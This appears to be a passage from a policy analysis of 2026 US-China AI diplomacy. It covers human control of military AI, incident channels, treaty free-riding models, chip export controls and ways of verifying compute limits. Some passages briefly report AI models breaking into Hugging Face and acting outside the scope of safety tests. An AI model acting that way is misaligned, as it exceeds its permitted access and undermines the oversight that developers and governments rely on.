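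The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

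The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view of what the countries should do, not as an agreement. No joint text is known, so although Bessent's version may be accurate, for now it is one government's description of a private conversation.

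| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits; next exchange "by November" | The same; next exchange "in November" | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel | Channel for "SI incidents" | Channel for "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, who staffs the channel, what follows an alert |
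| Military decisions | Humans always involved; no AI autonomy in major military actions | Xi calls for AI to stay under human control | What "involved" and "major" mean, and whether China accepts this wording |

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting. Bessent had said the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue, but the Chinese account of that meeting mentions no session on AI.

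The missing definitions matter most for the incident channel, because without them each government can decide that an embarrassing incident doesn't count. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even California's detailed definition of a critical incident did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

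Both the US and Chinese governments could have had incidents to report. The German Marshall Fund lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 alongside American models that acted outside the intended scope of safety tests in 2026. But a company usually learns of such an incident before its government does, and a researcher quoted by Lim and Kok said that the proposal left out the private sector. Earlier channels between the two countries have also not always worked. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

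"Humans should always be involved" is just as loose. It covers both a commander who approves each target and one who approves a list of a thousand targets that an AI system drew up. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted in late November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As it stands, neither military would have to change much to comply.

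A channel was probably the easiest thing for the two governments to agree on, because neither has to give up any AI capability. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other first, only to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. He thought it could become the first US-Chinese mechanism specifically for AI crises. Although its depth is close to zero, the channel will be worthwhile if it helps one government realise that a runaway model is not a deliberate attack.

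Fearon's model predicts that states that expect any serious deal to be unenforceable will discuss how to monitor one, make vague agreements for political purposes, or not bargain at all. The results of 2026 look like vague agreements, but fear of cheating doesn't seem to be the main reason. Trump's stated objection, that guardrails might make the United States lose its lead, is about the terms. His science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan, and that objection would apply even if China could be trusted completely. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved after Shenzhen.

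### Whether a crisis would break the deadlock

Writing for the think tank Chatham House in March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues expect an AI crisis to speed up progress because it would give governments less time to decide, weaken the groups that normally block agreements, and make cooperation look like the solution. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, for example, led to agreement on international nuclear safety norms. In Fearon's terms, a crisis makes going without an agreement worse for states, so they hold out for less time.

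The summer of 2026 tested this on a small scale. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and other companies then reported similar incidents. Two months later, the United States proposed an alert system and China agreed to a channel. Wilkinson and colleagues had recommended something like it in March, when they called for back-channels modelled on the "red phones" of the Cold War. The incidents probably helped, but they can't fully explain the agreement, because the leaders had agreed in May to hold talks. The incidents led to no limits on AI development, but nobody died in them, and Wilkinson and colleagues have much worse events in mind.

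A worse crisis might do less than expected to help governments agree. If an AI system shut down a country's power grid, other governments would fear such systems more, but their armed forces would also want them more. In Fearon's formula, governments hold out just as long if the value of winning the better deal rises as fast as the harm from having no deal. A crisis also wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because the country that is behind would still be catching up the following year. The two governments might also disagree about who caused the crisis.

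Wilkinson and colleagues accept that crises don't reliably produce good agreements, citing the disjointed response to COVID-19. They want governments to draft treaties and agree on unacceptable risks in advance, so that diplomats have something to sign when the political will appears. The 1963 test ban supports this advice. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers less than a year earlier, but they still could not agree on inspections and signed the version that didn't require them.

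If a crisis produced an AI treaty in the same way, the treaty would probably contain whatever the two sides had already worked out. At the end of 2026, that would be a communication channel and a general statement about human control. They could sign more if they had already drafted a limit on training, but to draft one they would have to decide whose developers cut back and by how much.

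## Getting enough states to join

If the United States and China agreed on whose developers would cut back and by how much, nearly 200 other countries would benefit without restraining their own developers, which economists call free riding. These countries would face less danger from a runaway model, while their developers carried on and perhaps picked up customers from the companies under the limit.

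A national law makes it hard for companies to free ride, but a state can free ride by staying out of a treaty. The economist Scott Barrett (2000) writes that participation remains voluntary even after a state joins, because it can still choose not to comply. Penalties may deter members from cheating, but they don't apply to states that never joined.

### The arithmetic of staying out

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce. In the model, a treaty's membership is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

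A simple version shows how small such a group can be. Suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that holds back loses 10, but its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. A state that holds back alone therefore has a net loss of 7. Treaty members decide together and hold back only if this makes each of them better off.

Suppose each state that joins an agreement gives up 10 and provides a benefit of 3 to every state, including those that stay out. Three members would each get 9, which is less than they give up, so they wouldn't join. Four would each get 12, a net gain of 2. None of the four wants to leave, because the other three would then leave too and the gain would disappear. A fifth state gets 12 without joining and would net only 5 if it joined, so it stays out.

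The four members net 2 each and the 96 outsiders get 12 each. If all 100 states joined, each would net 290. The stable treaty thus produces about 4% of the gain from full membership.

In this model, the number of members is the cost of restraint divided by the benefit, rounded up. The table keeps the cost at 10 and varies the benefit.

| Benefit to every state when one state holds back | Members of the stable treaty | Net gain per member | Net gain per state if all 100 joined |
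| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 590 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 290 |
| 1.5 | 7 | 0.5 | 140 |
| 0.11 | 91 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the last row, nearly every state joins, but there is hardly anything to gain. In two more complicated models used by Barrett (1994), treaties could do little to improve on what states would do anyway when many countries share a resource.

Real treaties are bigger than this. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 members. Some are large because they require little, which fits the last row. Others require more, but only from some countries. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels, while China had no target and the United States never ratified the agreement.

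Economists also disagree about the theory. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic view with an optimistic one, in which all the countries concerned can form a single stable group. One way to get that result is to assume that if any state leaves, everyone else stops cooperating. In the example, a state that left a treaty of 100 would lose all 290 of its net benefit, so it would stay. But the other 99 could still net 287 each by continuing without it, so their threat to stop is hard to believe. With only four members, the threat is believable because the remaining three would be better off stopping.

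### Few players for now

Frontier AI is an easier case than climate change because few states can build the most capable models. If only five states mattered and the payoffs were the same, a treaty would still have four members and one outsider. The five states together would collect 20 of a possible 25, or 80% of the available gain.

The comparison with pollution makes an AI agreement look easier than it is in one respect. A country that free rides on others' emission cuts gets a better climate, but a country that keeps building AI while others hold back may also take the lead from them. Staying out could then be worth much more than 12, and the members might stop holding back when they saw the outsider catching up.

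The benefits of restraint may also depend on every state joining. Suppose a single runaway model could do most of the harm, wherever it came from, so that no state benefits unless all five hold back. If all five do, each gains 15 and gives up 10. A state that stays out gets nothing, so free riding is no longer attractive. But one government that doubts the danger can now spoil the agreement for the other four. As in the stag hunt, each state needs to be confident that the others will hold back before it does so itself.

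The number of relevant states will probably grow. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a hundredth of the compute, the run would cost about $1.4 million, which almost any government and many companies could afford. Openly released models lower the cost further, because anyone can download one and pay only to adapt it. In the worked example, the number of relevant states would rise from five back towards 100, and a treaty among four of them would again achieve very little.

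Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, study what this trend does to agreements that limit AI by controlling chips. They divide enforcement into three tasks: checking that monitored chips follow the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each policy they define an enforcement breaking point, the amount of compute below which the policy no longer works. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. A very large data centre is easy to spot, but the less compute a violation needs, the more its building looks like any other.

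Which countries need to join depends on how high the limit is set. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed amount of compute, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The highest limit would allow a training run twice the size of the one for xAI's Grok 4, and only a few countries have developers who could exceed it. The lowest would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, and it would work only if nearly every country with a data centre cooperated.

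Their analysis covers only technical feasibility, and they accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may cause trouble earlier. The clearest example is a country that refuses to join. It may have a data centre large enough for satellites to detect, but it has not agreed to inspections.

### How the ozone treaty got everyone in

The best-known success against free riding is the Montreal Protocol. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it, although it requires real cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) argues that negotiators changed the incentive to join, mainly through trade restrictions and money.

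Within a year after the protocol took effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They later also stopped importing many products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members. A manufacturer therefore couldn't escape the rules by moving to a non-member country and selling back to its old customers.

Trade restrictions of this kind get stronger as more states join. Suppose that, in the 100-state example, an outsider loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it, and the members lose nothing. An outsider facing four members loses 0.4, much less than the 7 it saves by staying out. Once more than 70 states have joined, it loses more than 7 and would do better to join. If all 100 are members, a state that left would save 7 and lose 9.9. The same treaty could therefore end up with four members or a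 hundred, depending on whether membership passes 70.

The negotiators in Montreal dealt with this through the conditions for entry into force. To take effect, the protocol needed eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Early joiners knew they would not have to bear the costs until countries representing most of the market had joined.

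An AI treaty could have a similar clause, for instance delaying its limits until both the United States and China ratify it. Neither country would have to limit itself alone, but either could keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests named 44 countries that must ratify it before it takes effect, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

Money mattered most for poorer countries. In 1990, governments set up a fund through which rich members pay developing members' costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

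Payments don't always solve the problem, as the worked example shows. A fifth state would join for any payment above 7, and its restraint would be worth 12 to the four members together, so they could afford to pay it. But each of the four would then do better by leaving, because the other four states would still find restraint worthwhile. Payments work best when the countries that pay are going to cut back anyway, as most of the rich countries were with ozone-depleting chemicals.

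Countries were going to cut ozone-depleting chemicals partly because ozone was an unusually easy case. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the United States would gain from cuts even if it acted alone, and chemical companies were developing substitutes. Capable AI has no obvious substitute, because governments want the capability itself.

### Chips and markets as reasons to join

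The closest thing to Montreal's trade restrictions would be a rule that only members of an AI treaty can buy advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and that ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. A few governments could therefore allow chip sales only to countries that report their training runs.

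Governments already use these levers for other purposes. Since 19 November 2026, American exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough to complete a training run of roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year. Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

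The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the US Commerce Department thinks buyers there may pass them on. Qualifying American-owned companies in those countries are exempt. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that sales to third-party data centres abroad will face much closer scrutiny.

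On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on AI exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that its aims included preventing misuse. Until the ministry publishes a final list, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

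Neither country's controls work like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which a country could escape by joining the protocol and obeying it. The American controls apply to Chinese companies because of where they are headquartered, and no promise by the Chinese government about training runs or safety tests would change that. The controls are meant to keep China behind, so China has little reason to respond to them with restraint.

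The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 could more easily have become an incentive. It would have sorted countries worldwide into tiers with different access to chips, and the United States could in principle have moved a country up a tier in return for accepting safety rules. Industry and several allies protested. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it this November.

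Leverage also weakens when the target can find another supplier. Each advance by Chinese chipmakers would give China less reason to accept terms in exchange for access to American chips, and would give other countries another place to buy chips.

The current controls seem more likely to divide states into blocs than to bring them into one agreement. Indonesia shows how this could happen. In July it became a founding member of China's new AI organisation, and four months later the United States put it on the list of countries that need licences. The Commerce Department cited the risk of diversion, and there is no evidence that the two events are connected. But being offered membership by China and given extra paperwork by the United States could make Indonesian officials more inclined to follow China's rules.

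The controls could help an agreement in two ways. They may limit the number of states that can build frontier models, which would make free riding less of a problem. They also give Washington something to trade later, most easily with countries such as Malaysia or Brazil, which want data centres and are not close to threatening the American lead.

### Who needs to be in the room

Governments could start with the few states that matter most or with every state. A small group has fewer preferences to reconcile and can leave out states that would only weaken the text. A universal forum gives every country a say, including those that may build or host frontier models later. The main attempts under way in December 2026 differ in who takes part and who can block them.

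| Forum | Who takes part | Who can block it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Little to block, as it does not negotiate rules | New York meeting due in 2027 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories, including Russia and Indonesia | Members, depending on the organisation's rules | Signed in July 2026; no ratifications known |
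| Manchester Compact | G20, or a smaller coalition | Any G20 member, unless Britain goes ahead without it | Proposed in November 2026; no agreed text |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a weapons convention | Any party | Experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 |

The UN General Assembly set up its dialogue on AI in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It covers only civilian AI, and the chairs summarize the discussion rather than produce a treaty. Taking part requires almost nothing of a government, which explains why a universal forum was possible. The dialogue may still help countries without AI companies learn what they would want from a treaty.

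China's World AI Cooperation Organization is more formal than the AI summits. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, a legal form that the summits never had. But the organisation's published aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and none of them limits what a member may build.

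Xinhua also names Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Indonesia and Laos as founders. Without the United States, the organisation can't solve the free-rider problem in frontier AI. It could become useful if China used it to apply shared safety rules to its own developers, or if members gained access to Chinese technology by accepting such rules. It could also become just one bloc's institution.

### Britain's proposed compact

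Britain is trying to get both leading powers into a smaller forum. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Under the proposed Manchester Compact, countries would make sure people can step in, report AI incidents and have safety checked independently (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

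The G20 is a sensible choice by the logic of the worked example, because it is small and includes the United States, China and most other countries with serious developers. But its members decide by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable, and calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". If Britain goes ahead with only the willing countries, it will probably get stronger wording, but from governments whose companies don't build the most dangerous models.

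Free riding can also delay national law. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of parliament are pressing for stronger oversight now. A country can reasonably wait so that its companies don't bear costs that foreign rivals avoid, but if every government did this, none would legislate first. A compact on incident reporting would also be easier to write if Britain already had a working law to show other governments.

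### One veto in Geneva

The talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, show how hard it is to agree on a demanding text in a large forum. Countries have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

Support for rules on AI weapons was broad before the parties met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, then proposed a later deadline of 2028 for the draft, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons on 29 October. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a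 binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what followed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for such rules, so the tone is hostile to both governments, but the account of the drafting is detailed.

| When | What the draft told states to do |
| --- | --- |
| 23 October | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 |
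| Thursday evening, 19 November | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

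At the UN conference on autonomous weapons, Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The other governments gave up one term after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. A group of experts will draft a text over two years, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

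The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", which is defensible because the parties have never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons. But any party can still block the text in 2028, as it could in 2026, so the experts have a strong reason to write something that Russia and the United States already accept. Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

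The consensus rule is an extreme form of state consent because it lets a single state stop the others from writing a treaty. Under ordinary treaty law, a state that dislikes a treaty can only refuse to join it. Governments accept the consensus rule because it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations, and a text that those powers accepted would cover the armies most likely to use the weapons.

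The majority could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Governments frustrated with the same convention did this to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties are much stricter than anything the convention's consensus would have allowed. More than a hundred states have joined each, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could pressure outsiders by making the weapons disreputable, but its members would still face armies that use them.

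A treaty without the great powers is less suited to frontier AI than to landmines. A country that gives up landmines protects its own civilians even if the great powers keep theirs. If a hundred countries gave up training frontier models, they would gain very little protection, because most of them would not have trained any.

For weapons that few states can build, agreements have a better record when the leading powers agree first and then invite everyone else. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated the 1963 test ban among themselves, and more than a hundred states later joined. France and China stayed out and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980, but the three original members, which had carried out most of the atmospheric tests, stopped theirs. For AI, the first group would have to include at least the United States and China, and it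 would have less time before other states could do what its members had agreed not to do.

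## Checking that other states comply

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word. Verification means gathering and judging that evidence, and it rarely gives certainty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes it as giving one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

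In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of compute and let monitors follow it. Neither would have to train less, but each would get a warning when the other was about to build something very capable. The threshold could be 10²⁶ operations, as in California's SB 53.

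The two governments would have to decide what to observe, such as chips, electricity and records of use, and how reliably and quickly they need to detect an undeclared run. A run of that size would take 8,000 advanced chips a year, but 100,000 chips could finish it in a month. An inspector who visits once a year might arrive long after the developer had finished the model and copied it.

Somebody also has to judge ambiguous evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says developers' own reports don't replace outside oversight. Each government could judge the other's conduct for itself, or both could give the task to a joint technical body, as Daley suggests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* points out that Beijing has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, so America's CAISI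 may have difficulty even identifying its Chinese counterpart.

### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so could save much of the money they spend on armed forces. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why such agreements are rare, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

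Coe and Vaynman's explanation is that inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. A team that visits a military base to look for banned missiles finds out how to attack the base. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

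In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other offers it concessions for not doing so. A secret effort has a chance *p* of succeeding in each period. If it doesn't succeed, the other state has a chance *q* of noticing it. The first state keeps the deal if

*d* × [*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *p* × *G* − *k*

*S* is the largest reward the other state can offer for restraint, *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with new weapons than if it were caught and punished, *k* is the cost of trying, and *d* is again the weight of the next period. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

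With the invented values *S* = 20, *G* = 60, *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, if a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state needs only a 16% chance of noticing it. If the effort has a 30% chance of success in each period, the other state needs a 78% chance. A state therefore has to watch its rival more closely when the rival can build something decisive faster.

The next table, which also uses invented numbers, adds what a state loses by being watched. It assumes that the monitoring state would break the deal to exploit any advantage worth more than 6.

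| Access | Chance of noticing a violation in each period | Advantage the monitoring state could gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellites only | 30% | 0 |
| Records of use | 60% | 2 |
| Scheduled visits | 80% | 5 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95% | 12 |

Satellites are enough to check compliance for the slow weapon, without visits. For the fast weapon, only scheduled visits are both thorough enough and safe enough. If the sites also housed secret military work, so that a visit gave away an advantage of 9, no kind of access would support a deal, even though a deal would make both states better off.

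Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections gave away nothing useful, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A state with perfect monitoring would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by trying one.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

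Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, had another reason to keep inspectors out. The United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. The security office that concealed the programmes also protected him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites like these.

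This is good evidence that Saddam feared what inspectors would learn about him. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is less certain, because a government that already wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships but never their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one without sending inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France wanted any limits on land and air forces to include inspections. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend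 it.

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their missile forces, but in 1972 they agreed to similar limits in the SALT I treaty. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without entering its territory. It probably also helped that the Soviet Union was by then putting its military missiles in underground silos, which made them easier to tell apart from rockets for launching spacecraft.

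The other comparison concerns medium-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Later in the decade, American officials devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how permitted missiles worked. The two countries banned the medium-range missiles in 1987.

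Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. They chose the periods to differ from one another, not at random, so the periods are better evidence of how the trade-off works than of how often it decides the outcome. The trade-off explains why, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, inspectors closely watched reactors and enrichment plants but did not monitor the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

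### Missiles, microbes and data centres

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley uses a scheme that Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, published in 2023, which sorts technologies by two features. The first, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they can't, they have to look more closely. The second, integration, is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors will come across more unrelated secrets when a technology is widely used.

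| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Integration | What states agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes | Low | Limits checked by satellite |
| Large warships | Yes | High | Limits checked by ordinary intelligence |
| Nuclear fuel | Hardly | Low | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology | Hardly | High | A ban without an inspectorate |
| AI data centres | The building, but not its use | High | Nothing yet |

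A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. States let them in because nuclear plants are few and separate from most other military and industrial work. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but the secrets at risk were mainly about nuclear technology. Inspections also gave Moscow proof that West Germany was not building a bomb.

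Biotechnology lacks that separation. As Daley says, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the rest of the building may contain a company's trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but has no standing system for checking that states comply, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Governments spent years drafting a protocol to add inspections, until the United States rejected the text in 2001. Disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls also contributed to the rejection, and the technology made each of them harder to settle.

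Daley places frontier compute between missiles and biotechnology in how hard it is to monitor. A cluster of thousands of chips is a large industrial installation that needs power, cooling and parts from a handful of suppliers. But an outsider can't see whether the chips are training a new model, running an existing one for customers or analysing images for an army. What the chips compute is therefore about as hard to monitor as biotechnology.

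Governments could make AI easier to inspect, more like nuclear fuel, by keeping the largest training runs in data centres that do nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among its best practices. Using separate data centres for training would give developers less flexibility, since companies now switch chips between training and serving customers as demand changes.

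### Checking one declared training run

In Daley's example, a state that wanted to check the other's declarations would go through roughly five steps.

| Step | What it can establish | What it exposes | Readiness in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip counts | How many advanced chips a country has, and who owns them | How much compute it could mobilise | Good for new chips, poor for existing ones |
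| Facility declarations | Where the chips are | Sites that an enemy could attack | Satellites can check large sites now |
| Records of use | Whether known chips carried out an undeclared run | The pace and methods of research | Not ready to deploy |
| Inspection | Whether chips and monitoring equipment match the declaration | Layout, bottlenecks, other work on the site | Possible now, but limited to what people can see |
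| Challenge | Whether a suspicious site holds undeclared chips | Everything else at the site, and the accuser's sources | A legal model exists, but no state has used it |

Counting new chips is the most promising step, because so few factories make them. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and could halt production in the worst case. Chips already in use are harder to track. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners. Less than 1% of those Chinese chips could complete an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations in a year.

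Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine methods that the United States could put in place in about a year to check whether exported chips stay where they should, who uses them and whether the use is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could help monitor future agreements. A seller can require such checks as a condition of sale, but China would have to accept them voluntarily for chips it makes itself.

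States can use satellites to check another state's list of declared data centres. According to research that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could therefore stay just under that size if it lasted a year, but a three-month run would need about 32,000 chips, which satellites should find. If an agreement set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, even fairly quick runs at that threshold would fit in data centres too small for satellites to find reliably.

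Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to find the buildings that house only 15% of the world's frontier chips. It looked only for large sites, and governments with spies and more money could do better. They would probably still find more in the United States than in China, because American companies and local authorities publish so much. Coe and Vaynman describe the same imbalance in the Cold War, when the more open United States generally pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them.

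To learn what chips are doing, and not just how many there are and where, monitors need records that the operator can't alter undetected. The chips could keep these records themselves, or separate devices could measure their power use and network traffic. Monitors could also rerun part of a declared job and check whether the result matches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses one obstacle, which is that each government may distrust a processor supplied by the other.

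The trade-off is also sharpest for a company when it comes to records of use. Daley notes that even summary figures could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's data centres are. Cryptography may help, and Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without revealing anything else. The two governments might then learn that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, but nothing about how it worked. However, such a proof covers only the chips that the operator connects to the system.

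Inspectors can check that the chips in the building match the list and that nobody has tampered with the recording devices. They can also confirm that chips are switched off, which is the simplest claim to verify. But they can't tell by looking at a running rack whether its job is permitted or forbidden. Governments might accept visits more readily if they got something in return. For example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies offer their members help with peaceful uses.

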